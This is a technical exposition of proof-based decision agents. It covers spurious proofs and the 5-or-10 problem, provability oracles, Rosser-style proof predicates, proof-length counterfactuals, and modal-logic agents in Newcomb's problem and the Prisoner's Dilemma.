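To work out exactly which orders cause trouble, Benson-Tilsen gives A a provability oracle. A then doesn't have to search through candidate proofs, and "a proof exists" coincides with "the oracle answers yes". What remains is the order in which A asks its questions. For each action, A has a list of the possible payoffs, and it proceeds as follows:

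1. For the first action a, ask whether PA proves A = a → U = u, with u the first payoff on the list for a, then the second, and so on.
2. At the first yes, store that payoff for a and move to the next action, without asking about the rest of the list.
3. When every action has a stored payoff, take the action with the highest one. In a tie, take the tied action with the highest number.

The payoff depends only on the action, and U's code is clear enough for PA to prove the true conditional for each action. So A always eventually gets a positive answer and stores a result.

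For each action, A stores either the true payoff or the first payoff on that action's list, so the order of the rest of the list doesn't matter. Suppose A stores a payoff y for action a that differs from the true payoff u. Then PA proves both A = a → U = y and A = a → U = u. Since U has only one output, PA also proves A ≠ a. It therefore proves every conditional that begins with A = a, including the first one A tries, so y must be the first payoff on the list. PA can prove that A always stores one of these two payoffs.

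For the theorem, one payoff beats another if it is higher, or if the two are equal and its action has the higher number.

- An action is above another if its true payoff beats the other's true payoff. Otherwise it is below.
- Action b dominates action a if b's true payoff and b's first-tried payoff both beat a's first-tried payoff.
- An action is safe if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

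Benson-Tilsen proves that there is always exactly one safe action and that A takes it. There cannot be two, because a safe action dominates every action above it and is not dominated by any action below it, which makes all the others unsafe.

To see why A's action must be safe, suppose A takes b. The payoff A has stored for b must then be the true one, because any other would make a provable sentence false, which soundness rules out.

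Suppose first that some action a below b dominates b. Inside PA, assume □(A ≠ b). Then the answer to A's first question about b is yes, so A stores b's first-tried payoff. For a, it stores either the true payoff or the first-tried one, and either is higher than the payoff stored for b. So A does not take b. PA thus proves □(A ≠ b) → A ≠ b, and by Löb's theorem it proves A ≠ b. But A takes b, which contradicts the soundness of PA.

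Suppose that b fails to dominate some action a above it. Since A took b, it cannot have stored a's true payoff, so it stored a's first-tried payoff, and b's true payoff beats that. As b does not dominate a, b's first-tried payoff must lose to a's. PA can verify the yes answer A received about a, so the same argument applies. If A ≠ b were provable, A would store b's first-tried payoff, which loses to the one stored for a. Löb's theorem again gives a proof of A ≠ b and a contradiction.

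### The 5-or-10 problem with numbers

Let a₅ be action 1 and a₁₀ be action 2, with possible payoffs 0, 5 and 10. The theorem gives these results:

| First payoff tried for a₅ | First payoff tried for a₁₀ | A takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | a₅ |
| 10 | 0 | a₅ |
| 5 | 10 | a₁₀ |
| 0 | 5 | a₁₀ |
| 0 | 0 | a₁₀ (but a₅ if it has the higher number) |

In the first row, a₅'s true payoff and first-tried payoff are both 5, which beats 0, the first payoff tried for a₁₀. So a₅ dominates a₁₀ and is safe. This is the derivation above, with both marked lines in place. PA also proves A = a₁₀ → U = 10 here, but A never queries the oracle about U = 10 because the oracle has already answered yes for U = 0.

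In the third row, A first looks for a proof of the true payoff for each action. It stores 5 and 10 and takes a₁₀. A spurious proof exists here too: PA proves that A takes a₁₀, so it proves A ≠ a₅ and therefore A = a₅ → U = 0. But A never looks for that proof, so a spurious proof can exist without causing a bad choice.

With more actions, A's choice can be even worse. Suppose A has a hundred actions with different positive payoffs. It first tries some positive number for the worst action and 0 for each of the others. The worst action then dominates all the others, so A takes it.

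The order of questions is part of A's code, so the rows describe different programs. PA proves A = a₅ about the program in the first row and A = a₁₀ about the one in the third. A designer who edits the list of payoffs therefore changes which theorems PA can prove about A, as well as which one A finds first.

### Trying the best payoff first

A designer who already knew the true payoffs could put each of them first on its list, and A would then store only true payoffs. The more useful case is a designer who knows only the actions and the range of possible payoffs. For this case, Benson-Tilsen derives the corollary that the only order that guarantees the best available result is to start, for every action, with a payoff at least as high as any possible one.

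The proof uses the action a with the lowest first-tried payoff. Suppose some possible payoff y is higher than that. Another action b might have y as its true payoff, and then b dominates a. The agent A will therefore never take a, even if a's true payoff is the highest of all. This can be ruled out only if the lowest first-tried payoff is at least as high as every possible payoff, which means that every action's first-tried payoff must be that high.

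If the possible payoffs have no upper limit, A can start each list with a formal symbol ∞ that counts as higher than any number. Suppose PA proved A ≠ a for some action a. A would store ∞ for that action and then take some action with ∞ stored. But no action has a payoff of ∞, so PA would have proved something false about the action A takes. PA is sound, so this cannot happen. Therefore PA does not prove A ≠ a for any action a, and A stores only true payoffs. Benson-Tilsen compares this to the diagonal rule, under which an agent does a if it proves that it will not do a.

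When the possible payoffs have a maximum, a spurious proof may still exist, but it does no harm. In the 5-or-10 problem, suppose A tries 10 first for both actions and a₁₀ has the higher number, so it wins ties. PA proves A = a₁₀ → U = 10, and nothing A stores for a₅ can exceed 10, so A takes a₁₀. PA can prove this, so it also proves A ≠ a₅ and therefore A = a₅ → U = 10. A then stores a spurious 10 for a₅ but still takes a₁₀ on the tie-break. If a₅ had the higher number, the spurious 10 would make A take a₅, which contradicts A ≠ a₅. So with that numbering there is no spurious proof, and A stores the true payoff of 5.

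Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, build the best-first order into the agent's main loop. Their agent starts with the best outcome and checks every action for a proof that it leads there, then moves to the second-best outcome, and so on. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action a, it would also prove that a leads to the best outcome. The agent would then either take a, contradicting the first proof, or take another action that provably leads to the best outcome.

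This protection works only when the agent's questions are about its own action, because it depends on the agent contradicting any proof that it won't do a. Soares and Fallenstein use the same procedure to find the best action for a different program, which always outputs Low. The actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program does not output Med, so it also proves that if the program outputs Med, the outcome is worth 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it reports Med as the best action. The program outputs Low whatever the procedure reports, so it never contradicts the proof that it won't output Med.

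### Rosser's comparison

In the oracle model, A tries payoffs in order. A search without an oracle tries candidate proofs in order, so its result for a₁₀ is the payoff u whose conditional, A = a₁₀ → U = u, has the earliest proof. The statement that it finds payoff 0 must therefore compare proofs: A = a₁₀ → U = 0 has a proof that comes before any proof of the conditional for another payoff.

Rosser's two-target search supplies the standard example of such a sentence. Write □ᴿφ for the sentence that this search, with targets φ and ¬φ, reports success for φ:

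there is a y such that y encodes a proof of φ and no z ≤ y encodes a proof of ¬φ.

Logicians call this witness comparison, and *The provability logic of all provability predicates* (2022) describes it as the idea behind Rosser provability. Although □ᴿφ is true exactly when □φ is, PA cannot prove this in general. PA proves ¬□ᴿ⊥, so if it also proved □⊥ → □ᴿ⊥, it would prove ¬□⊥, its own consistency. So an agent reasoning in PA cannot, in general, infer from the existence of a proof alone that the search reaches it before a rival. It has to derive this from the details of the particular search, if it can.

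□ᴿ also differs from □ in which derivability conditions it satisfies. Kurahashi (2019), in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*, notes that □ᴿ always satisfies D1 but never both D2 and D3. If it satisfied all three, Löb's theorem would hold for □ᴿ. PA proves ¬□ᴿ⊥, which is the same as □ᴿ⊥ → ⊥, so by Löb's theorem it would prove ⊥.

D2 might fail in a model of PA + □⊥, where every sentence has a non-standard "proof". Both φ and ¬φ have proofs there, so □ᴿφ is true exactly when φ has a proof that comes before any proof of ¬φ. If the proofs of φ and φ → ψ come before those of their negations, but the proof of ¬ψ comes before that of ψ, then □ᴿφ and □ᴿ(φ → ψ) are true and □ᴿψ is false, which violates D2. D3 fails similarly if □ᴿφ is true but a proof of ¬□ᴿφ comes before any proof of □ᴿφ.

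Whether such a model exists depends on the enumeration, the formula that expresses "y encodes a proof of φ". David Guaspari and Robert Solovay's 1979 method gives enumerations for which D2 and D3 both fail. Kurahashi reports that Claudio Bernardi and Franco Montagna constructed others for which D2 holds, as did Toshiyasu Arai, who also constructed some for which D3 holds. Montagna showed that PA does not prove D2 as a single statement about all formulas when the enumeration is Gödel's own proof formula.

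PA proves σ → □σ for every sentence σ claiming that some number passes a mechanical test, which is the formal version of Σ₁-completeness. Kurahashi gives a short proof that □ᴿ lacks this stronger property under every enumeration. The proof uses a sentence σ equivalent to "¬σ has a proof, and σ has no earlier proof".

1. If a proof of σ comes first, σ is false. So PA proves □ᴿσ → ¬σ.
2. Suppose PA also proved σ → □ᴿσ. Then it would prove σ → ¬σ, and therefore ¬σ.
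3. Since PA is consistent, σ would have no proof, so ¬σ would have a proof with no earlier proof of σ. But that is what σ claims, so σ would be true.
4. PA proves every true sentence of this form, so it would prove σ as well as ¬σ, a contradiction.

Even when an agent's search succeeds at the first hit, PA may be unable to prove in general that the search succeeds on facts of that kind.

The formulas that Kurahashi compares agree about every actual number, so when run as searches they output the same proofs in the same order. They differ only in what PA can prove about them. For example, a search could follow the usual order until it meets a proof of ⊥ and then switch to a different order. PA is consistent, so the search never switches, but PA cannot prove that it never does. So whether D2 holds can depend on the order after the switch, even though no run ever uses that order. Kurahashi also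 constructed Rosser predicates that satisfy the older derivability conditions of David Hilbert and Paul Bernays, even though PA proves their consistency statements. One of these conditions is that, if PA proves φ → ψ, it also proves that success on φ implies success on ψ. Some combinations of conditions remain unsettled, and *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) lists two as open problems.

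Self-referential sentences can depend on the enumeration too. A Gödel sentence is equivalent to the claim that it has no proof, and a Rosser sentence is equivalent to "if I have a proof, my negation has an earlier one". Blanck (2006) contrasts the two in *On Rosser sentences and proof predicates*. All Gödel sentences of a theory are provably equivalent to its consistency statement, whatever the proof predicate. Guaspari and Solovay found that all Rosser sentences are provably equivalent to one another under some proof predicates but not under others.

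Nobody seems to know which case applies to the codings in ordinary use. Solovay (2003), in *Rosser sentences*, wrote that his paper with Guaspari sheds no light on "natural" Rosser sentences and that he had no idea how to define "natural". As examples of the problem, he gave the exact codings in the standard textbooks by Stephen Kleene and Joseph Shoenfield, and he didn't know whether the answer was even the same for both. Aguilera (2021), in *881*, a post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, reported that the question for Gödel's own predicate was still open as far as he knew. An agent that tries raw candidate proofs in order could run into questions this hard about its own search. The oracle model avoids them because A asks about payoffs one at a time, and the first question for each action settles the matter.

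The two targets of Rosser's search contradict each other, so PA proves at most one of them and the order of search never changes the result. But A's targets, A = a₁₀ → U = 0 and A = a₁₀ → U = 10, can both be true. If PA proves A ≠ a₁₀, it proves both, and the order determines which one A finds first.

### An agent that accepts any valid proof

An agent might let another program search for proofs and only check the ones it receives. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (March 2012), Vladimir Slepnev asks what happens if that program is malicious but can only supply valid proofs. He credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the problem of spurious proofs.

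The world program U returns 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action. The agent A receives a proof P and checks whether it validly shows, for some action a and payoff u, that taking a yields u and that not taking a yields at most u. If so, a is provably the best action, and A takes it. Otherwise A works out the problem itself.

The supplier cannot simply write out a proof about what A does when given that very proof, because the proof would have to contain a description of itself and could never be long enough. Slepnev therefore has a program Q generate it. Let X be the sentence

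"if A, given Q's output, takes action 1, then U = 5, and if it does not, then U ≤ 5".

Q tries all proofs until it finds one of X, and outputs it. X and Q refer to each other, which self-referential programming makes possible. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose X has a proof. Q's search is exhaustive, so Q finds one.
2. A checks this proof, sees that it is valid, and takes action 1.
3. U pays 5. This makes the first half of X true, and the second half is true because A did take action 1.
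4. PA can formalise these steps, so it proves □X → X.
5. By Löb's theorem PA proves X. Q therefore finds a proof of X, and A takes action 1.

No step here requires knowing the order of the proofs. Q has a single target and no budget, so PA can prove that Q finds a proof of X if one exists. The harm comes from the choice of target. PA also proves the corresponding sentence for action 2, that taking it yields 10 and not taking it yields at most 10, and A would have acted on that proof if Q had searched for it. Both sentences are theorems, so checking their validity cannot single out the one that leads to 10.

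The same thing can happen without malice. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a version of U that runs a long computation before it returns 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best then has to cover this computation, which makes the proof long. The spurious proof for action 1 doesn't need to cover that branch of U, so it stays about as short as before. A designer who starts the search with actions likely to have short proofs may then get the spurious one. If U returns 0 instead of 10 after the long computation, action 1 is best, and the agent may take the right action because of a spurious proof.

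### Proof length as a test of counterfactuals

In the simple version of 5-or-10, the natural proof that a₁₀ pays 10 follows from U's code in a few lines. A spurious proof that it pays 0 has to use Löb's theorem and facts about A's search. This suggests that a short proof may be a sign of a genuine counterfactual, a correct statement of what would happen if the agent acted differently. In May 2015, after a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a genuine counterfactual consequence of φ.

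The conjecture is informal because "genuine counterfactual consequence" has no agreed definition, so a counterexample has to rely on a case where intuition is clear. Slepnev's slow branch is not a counterexample, because PA has a short proof there that A takes action 1. It therefore has short proofs both that any other action would yield at most 5 and that it would yield more than 5. Neither proof has to trace the long computation, so neither becomes much shorter than the other as the computation grows.

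Sam Eisenstat did find a counterexample, presented in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves A = 1 → U = 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Since PA is consistent, action 1 would pay 10 as far as anyone can tell. But PA proves A = 1 → U = 0. With the steps filled in, the argument is this:

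1. Let T be PA with the extra axiom "A = 1 and U ≠ 0".
2. T proves that PA is consistent, because otherwise action 1 would pay 0.
3. T proves that PA proves A = 1 → U = 10, because the agent takes action 1 only in that case. PA can verify that this proof exists, so T also proves that PA proves A = 1.
4. Putting these together, T proves that PA proves "A = 1 and U = 10", and hence T's extra axiom. A consistent theory remains consistent when we add one of its own theorems as an axiom, so T proves that T is consistent.
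5. By Gödel's second theorem, T is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the extra axiom, which means that it proves A = 1 → U = 0.

PA does not prove A = 1 → U ≠ 0, because in a model of PA + □⊥ everything is "provable", so the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. PA does prove A = 1 → U = 0, so the conjecture gives the wrong conditional. The actual agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

The same model shows that PA does not prove A ≠ 1. So the proof of A = 1 → U = 0 is not spurious in the sense defined above, and excluding proofs that rely on A ≠ 1 would not remove it. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* locates the fault in step 3, which reasons from the agent's action back to the success of the proof search that caused it. This is valid logic, but the post calls it "causally backwards". In a causal model, one finds what an action would lead to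 by cutting the links from the action to its causes and following only its effects. According to the post, logic has no good counterpart of this operation yet. A causal network without cycles might not supply one. *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* points out that a single nontrivial cycle would rule out such a network, for instance two sentences that are counterfactual consequences of each other but lead to different counterfactual worlds.

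In the example above, the wrong conditional has a proof and the intuitively right one has none. If the agent searches only for proofs of at most n symbols, both have proofs, but the wrong one's is much shorter when n is large. The argument above still proves the wrong conditional, and its length grows only like log n because n appears in it only as a numeral. PA now also proves the right conditional, A = 1 → U = 10, because a proof can trace the agent's whole search and verify that the agent takes action 2. Any such proof has more than n symbols. If there were a shorter one, the agent would have found it, taken action 1 and, by the argument above, received 0, which is impossible because PA is consistent and U pays 10 for that action. The proof of the right conditional is also spurious, since it depends on A ≠ 1.

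Patrick LaVictoire proposed a repair in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, after discussions with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell. It changes the premises used when measuring proof length. Given a set of axioms S, one compares the shortest proof of φ from S with the shortest proof of ¬φ from S. The resulting value is 1 if only φ has a proof and 0 if only ¬φ has one. If S is inconsistent, both have proofs, and the value is close to 1 when the proof of φ is much shorter.

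In Eisenstat's example, S contains PA, the statement that PA is consistent, and A = 1. These premises contradict each other, but the contradiction takes some work to derive. U = 10 follows directly from U's code, the consistency of PA and A = 1. A proof that U = 0 requires Gödel's second theorem, so it is longer, and the measure correctly favours 10. LaVictoire conjectured that, given strong enough axioms, the measure would generally pick out the right payoff for a certain class of agents and environments describable in provability logic. According to a later note at the top of the post, this version also fails because of another counterexample by Eisenstat.

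LaVictoire's notes on the measure suggest where it is weak. Inconsistent premises can be used to derive anything, so a proof that reaches the contradiction can reach any conclusion soon afterwards. The values therefore stay away from 0 and 1 by an amount that depends on how long the contradiction takes to derive. He thinks this may be reasonable when the contradiction takes a long time to derive. A mathematician who assumes that Fermat's Last Theorem is false, for example, could still work out a good deal of what would follow. But the measure works poorly on Slepnev's slow branch. If verifying the true payoff takes longer than deriving the contradiction, the shortest proofs of the right and wrong payoffs both go through the contradiction, and the measure hardly distinguishes them. It also doesn't capture how mathematicians reasoned fairly coherently in naive set theory before Russell's paradox,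 even though the theory's axioms quickly lead to a contradiction.

Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Counterfactual Induction* modifies it so that proof length determines what happens in impossible worlds, which requires replacing probability distributions with a more general kind of valuation. This defines the proof-length idea precisely, but Eisenstat's original example is still a test of whether short proofs lead to the right counterfactuals.

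## Replacing the search with an oracle

A provability oracle is a hypothetical device that correctly answers whether PA proves any given sentence. Benson-Tilsen's agent has such an oracle, but the order of its questions can still lead it to the worse action. An older agent, which Vladimir Slepnev presented in December 2011 in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, asks one more kind of question first, which makes the order in which it tries payoffs irrelevant. Slepnev credits the basic idea there to Vladimir Nesov and himself.

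Slepnev was dissatisfied with an earlier version that searched for proofs up to a fixed length. The limit was an arbitrary constant in the agent's code, not determined by the environment U. Without a limit, the search could stop at a spurious proof. A halting oracle, which answers whether any given program eventually stops, avoids both problems. The agent can check whether PA proves φ by asking the oracle whether an exhaustive search for a proof of φ halts. It can check whether PA proves any payoff for an action in the same way, because the search for such a proof is also a program.

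### The agent in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take one box or two. The first box holds 1,000. The second holds 1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. Call taking only the second box action 1 and taking both boxes action 2. In Slepnev's version the predictor simply runs the agent, so U works as follows:

1. Put 1,000 in the first box.
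2. Run A. If it outputs 1, put 1,000,000 in the second box. Otherwise leave it empty.
3. Run A again. If it outputs 1, return the contents of the second box. Otherwise return the contents of both.

A has the source code of U and of itself, and takes three steps:

1. For each action a, ask whether PA proves A ≠ a. At the first yes, take a.
2. For each action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves A = a → U = u. If some action has no such payoff, break down.
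3. Take the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Step 1 is the diagonal rule, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. Two lemmas show that A takes one box.

**Lemma 1.** PA proves A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 → U = 1,000.

Both follow from U's code. If A outputs 1, it does so on both runs, and U returns 1,000,000. If A outputs 2, the second box is empty and U returns 1,000.

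**Lemma 2.** PA proves no other payoff for either action.

Suppose that PA proved A = 1 → U = 42. It also proves A = 1 → U = 1,000,000, and U has only one output, so PA would prove A ≠ 1. Step 1 would then make A take an action that PA proves it doesn't take, which is impossible because PA is sound. The same argument works for action 2.

Step 1 therefore never fires. Step 2 finds exactly 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, so A takes one box in step 3.

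Slepnev first wrote that a second payoff would make the theory "inconsistent", then changed the word to "unsound" after a reader objected. The difference matters because a consistent theory can still mislead this agent. Suppose A uses PA + □⊥ instead of PA, and checks action 1 before action 2 in step 1.

1. PA + □⊥ proves that a contradiction has a proof, so it proves that every sentence has one, including A ≠ 1.
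2. It therefore proves that A's first check succeeds and that A takes action 1. So it also proves A ≠ 2.
3. The theory is consistent, so it does not prove A ≠ 1 as well. When A actually asks the oracle, the first answer is no.
4. The second answer is yes, because of line 2. A takes both boxes and gets 1,000.

The theory proves A = 1, but A outputs 2. This could not happen with an ordinary program that halts. It can happen here because A's run includes the oracle's "no" in line 3, which the theory cannot verify.

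### Why an agent would follow the diagonal rule

An instruction to do whatever one has proved one will not do is harmless if the theory is sound, because the agent never has to carry it out. Its presence in the code still prevents spurious proofs about a. Such proofs would require a proof of A ≠ a, which PA cannot have, because it would cause A to take action a and so make the proved statement false. In the discussion below Slepnev's post, Nesov dates his explicit version of the rule, "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity", to April 2011. He had seen the rule used without an oracle, where one had to show separately that the agent would find the intended proofs. When Slepnev proposed the oracle, Nesov pointed out that combining the two gave a much cleaner result.

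It follows that PA remains consistent when we add the axiom A = a, for any action a. The agent can therefore work out the consequences of each action without reaching a contradiction, even though it takes only one. One participant in the discussion initially saw this as a general way to construct counterfactual worlds, but then decided it was less interesting. Replacing every copy of A in the world with an equivalent program that PA cannot analyse would have much the same effect, but finding all those copies is a large part of the original problem.

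Readers also discussed giving the agent a small chance of acting at random, which would make every action possible too. This works in Newcomb's problem if both runs of A share their random draws. If the draws are independent, an A that is set to take both boxes has no reason to change. When the second run takes one box by accident, the first run has usually output 2, so the box is empty. One box then seems to pay about 0 and two boxes about 1,000. The objection was that separate copies of an agent, such as two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, can't realistically be expected to share their random draws.

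### What the oracle settles and what PA still cannot prove

With an oracle, A can find out whether any sentence is provable, including when it has no proof, so A does not depend on the order of candidate proofs or on a budget. In 5-or-10, the starred steps in the derivation of the bad choice no longer need information about the search order, but the diagonal rule now blocks that derivation.

No program can implement this agent in general, because it would have to decide provability in PA. A program that always outputs 1 matches A's behaviour in Newcomb's problem, but somebody has to carry out the argument above to know that it does.

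PA cannot carry out that argument. Lemma 2 states that certain sentences have no proof, and PA proves no sentence of the form ¬□φ. Nor does PA prove A = 1, since it would then prove A ≠ 2 and step 1 would fire. PA can verify each "yes" that the oracle gives but never a "no", so it has to allow for the possibility that step 1 fires. If A checks action 1 first, there are three cases:

| What holds of PA's proofs | What A does | Payoff |
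|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | Takes action 1, because the first check succeeds | 1,000,000 |
| ¬□⊥ and □□⊥ | Takes action 2, because the second check succeeds | 1,000 |
| ¬□□⊥ | Takes action 1 in step 3 | 1,000,000 |

In the second row, PA is consistent but proves □⊥. From □⊥ it derives that A's first check succeeds, so it proves A = 1 and therefore A ≠ 2. Because PA is consistent, it doesn't prove A ≠ 1, so only the second check succeeds.

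In the third row, neither check can succeed. If PA proved A ≠ 1, it could verify that the first check succeeds, so it would also prove A = 1 and be inconsistent. If PA proved A ≠ 2, it could verify that step 1 fires on some action, which would have to be action 1. PA would then prove □(A ≠ 1), and therefore □⊥.

The third row describes what actually happens, because PA is sound. The axiom ¬□□⊥, which states that PA + ¬□⊥ is consistent, is enough to prove that A takes one box. The weaker axiom ¬□⊥ is not enough, because it does not rule out the second row.

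These other cases can affect what the agent actually does. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose a player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Two copies of the agent cooperate, because PA proves that they act alike and hence that cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1. Now suppose A checks "defect" first in step 1, and its opponent B is identical except that it checks "cooperate" first. If □⊥ held, A would defect and B would cooperate, giving A 5 and B 0. PA cannot exclude this case, so the only payoff it could prove for A's defection is 5, and the only one for B's cooperation is 0.

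Suppose A gets through step 2. It has found a payoff of 5 for defecting, so it defects, and that payoff is correct only if B cooperates. But B would cooperate only if the highest payoff it had found were 0, and defecting always pays at least 1. So A never gets through step 2, and it breaks down. The oracle removes the order of proofs from the agent's code, but the order of actions in step 1 remains, and a difference in that order can prevent two nearly identical agents from cooperating.

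The agent also breaks down in any other problem where PA proves no payoff for some action. Slepnev notes that such problems often arise in games between different players. A reader suggested treating an unproved payoff as 0. Slepnev agreed that such a variation would run, but he was reluctant to call it optimal. He claims only that if PA proves some action is the best one, the agent takes it.

### Fallenstein's objection

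Benja Fallenstein later questioned whether the payoffs that PA proves are the ones an agent should compare. By Gödel's completeness theorem, PA proves A = a → U = u exactly when U = u holds in every model of PA in which A = a. So the agent in effect judges an action by what happens in the models where it takes that action.

These models are unusual when the action is one that A does not really take. Suppose A gets through step 2 and picks its action in step 3. The proofs it relied on exist in every model, and in a model where step 1 does not fire, no action has a second provable payoff. A therefore makes the same choice there as in reality. A takes a different action a only in models where step 1 fires, and since PA has no real proof of A ≠ a, step 1 fires on a non-standard proof. In Newcomb's problem, A takes both boxes only in models of the table's second row. This does no harm there, since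 U is 1,000 in every model where A takes both boxes.

It does matter when the payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent. Fallenstein's example is a variant of 5-or-10, with payoffs added here. Action 2 always pays 5. Action 1 pays 0 if PA proves A ≠ 1, and 10 otherwise.

Since PA never proves that A avoids an action it takes, any program that takes action 1 gets 10. But A takes action 2. The reason is that PA proves A = 1 → U = 0, by the following argument inside PA:

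1. Assume □(A = 1 → U = 0), and suppose that A = 1.
2. If A took action 1 in step 1, then PA proves A ≠ 1, so U = 0.
3. If A reached step 3, it had found 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. PA has no other payoff for either, because a second payoff would have made step 1 fire. A would then have taken action 2, contrary to the supposition.
4. So □(A = 1 → U = 0) → (A = 1 → U = 0), and Löb's theorem gives A = 1 → U = 0.

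By the diagonal rule, PA does not prove A ≠ 1, so this is not a spurious proof, but the agent still gets 5 when 10 was available. In every model where A takes action 1, it does so because of a "proof" that it won't, and U penalises taking the action for that reason.

A defender of the agent can reply that PA is too weak for this problem. If the agent uses PA + ¬□⊥ while U still refers to proofs in PA, and the agent checks action 1 first, it takes action 1. A PA-proof of A ≠ 1 would let PA verify that the first check succeeds, so PA would be inconsistent. The stronger theory rules this out and therefore proves that action 1 pays 10. However, changing U to refer to proofs in the stronger theory creates a corresponding problem for that theory.

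One could also reply that U is unfair to the agent, because the payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent as well as on what the agent does. Fallenstein accepts that no agent does well on every problem, but worries that this agent has no indication that anything is wrong. When PA proves no payoff for an action, the agent can tell that its theory is inadequate. Here PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, which is all the agent requires, but the payoff for action 1 is intuitively the wrong one.

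Soares and Fallenstein treat proof search as one of two attempts to formalise counterpossibles, statements about what would follow from something logically impossible. On that reading, the formal answer in the example is well defined but differs from the one people want.

### The agent as a formula

Since the agent acts only on what PA proves, one can describe it in the modal logic GL (Gödel–Löb provability logic). GL's formulas contain propositional variables, the usual connectives and □. Solovay showed that the laws of GL are complete for general statements about provability in PA.

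*From halting oracles to modal logic* explains the translation with a simple case. U returns 10 if A takes a₁ and 5 otherwise. A asks whether PA proves A = a₁ → U = 10, and takes a₁ if it does. Next it asks the same about a₂, and if neither has a proof it takes a₂ anyway. Let p stand for "A = a₁" and q for "U = 10". PA can read off from the two programs that

p ↔ □(p → q) and q ↔ p.

Substituting the second into the first gives p ↔ □(p → p). PA proves p → p, so □(p → p) is true, and A takes a₁.

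If U instead returns 10 for a₂, then q ↔ ¬p, and the equation becomes p ↔ □(p → ¬p), which is the same as p ↔ □¬p. Its solution is p = □⊥, because substituting □⊥ for p turns the right-hand side into □¬□⊥, the statement that PA proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem this is equivalent to □⊥. Since PA is consistent, □⊥ is false, so A takes a₂ and again gets 10.

A solution of such an equation is a fixed point. In GL, every equation p ↔ F(p) in which p occurs only inside boxes has a fixed point without variables, and all its fixed points are provably equivalent. The agent meets this condition because it only checks what PA proves about U. It never runs U, since U would run A again, and so on forever. U may run the agent, so A's action can occur outside boxes in U's formula.

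A program can find these fixed points and work out whether they are true. To work out their truth, it can assign each formula a truth value at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, where □φ is true at a level if φ is true at all lower levels. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □φ is true there, as in models of PA + □⊥. At level 1, □⊥ is false and □□⊥ is true. The first two rows of the Newcomb table are these two levels. The value of a formula without variables eventually settles at its actual truth value. PA proves the formula if it is true at every level.

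So a program can compute what the oracle agent does in any problem expressible in this language, even though no program can answer every question one could ask the oracle.

### Dropping the diagonal rule

Slepnev's modal version of the agent, in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2014), has no diagonal rule. It considers a finite list of actions and outcomes, collects every provable sentence of the form "if I take this action, I get this outcome", and picks an action that appears with the best outcome. The 2011 agent looked for only one payoff per action, so a bad spurious payoff could keep it from finding a good one, whereas the modal agent finds every provable payoff. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, PA would also prove that the action leads to every outcome, including the best, so the agent could pick it.

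Slepnev wrote that spurious proofs could never lead this agent to a suboptimal outcome. The post also included the suggestion that such proofs do not exist, which a commenter corrected. A harmless spurious proof can appear when the agent breaks ties in favour of the better action, as in 5-or-10 with the best payoff tried first. The correct claim is that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious proofs.

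The number of outcomes has to be finite because the agent's formula must cover every combination of answers. *From halting oracles to modal logic* builds the formula by listing each set of action–outcome pairs that might be provable and running the agent's code on each set. With two actions and three outcomes, there are 6 pairs and 64 sets.

Fallenstein's results use a best-first version, which goes through outcomes and actions in the same order as Soares and Fallenstein's agent but asks an oracle about each pair. If every answer is no, it takes action 1.

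### The optimality result

The modal agent may need a stronger theory than PA. Consider a problem with two actions, where action 1 leads to a good outcome if PA is consistent and a bad one otherwise, and action 2 does the reverse. Working up through the levels gives:

| Level | First provable sentence on the agent's list | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Action 1 leads to good | 1 | Bad |
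| 1 | Action 2 leads to good | 2 | Bad |
| 2 | Action 1 leads to bad | 1 | Good |
| 3 and above | Action 2 leads to bad | 2 | Bad |

At level 1, for instance, "action 2 leads to good" is provable because the agent doesn't take action 2 at level 0. The values settle at level 3, so the actual agent takes action 2 and gets the bad outcome. If the agent instead uses PA + ¬□⊥, it can prove at once that action 1 leads to the good outcome, so it takes action 1.

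Fallenstein proved that a repair of this kind exists for every fair modal problem. For each such problem, there is a true sentence φ such that the best-first agent, using PA + φ, gets the best outcome any agent can get. A problem is fair, or provably extensional, if GL proves that two agents with the same actions get the same outcomes. Newcomb's problem as Slepnev wrote it is fair because its predictor only runs the agent.

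In a fair problem, each action i leads to a fixed outcome f(i). Let φ be the sentence that lists these outcomes. PA + φ then proves that the best action leads to the best outcome, so the agent takes that action if it has not stopped earlier. If it stopped earlier, it took an action that provably leads to an outcome at least as good. Since φ is true and PA is sound, the agent gets that outcome. No available outcome is better than the best one, so the agent's outcome is equally good.

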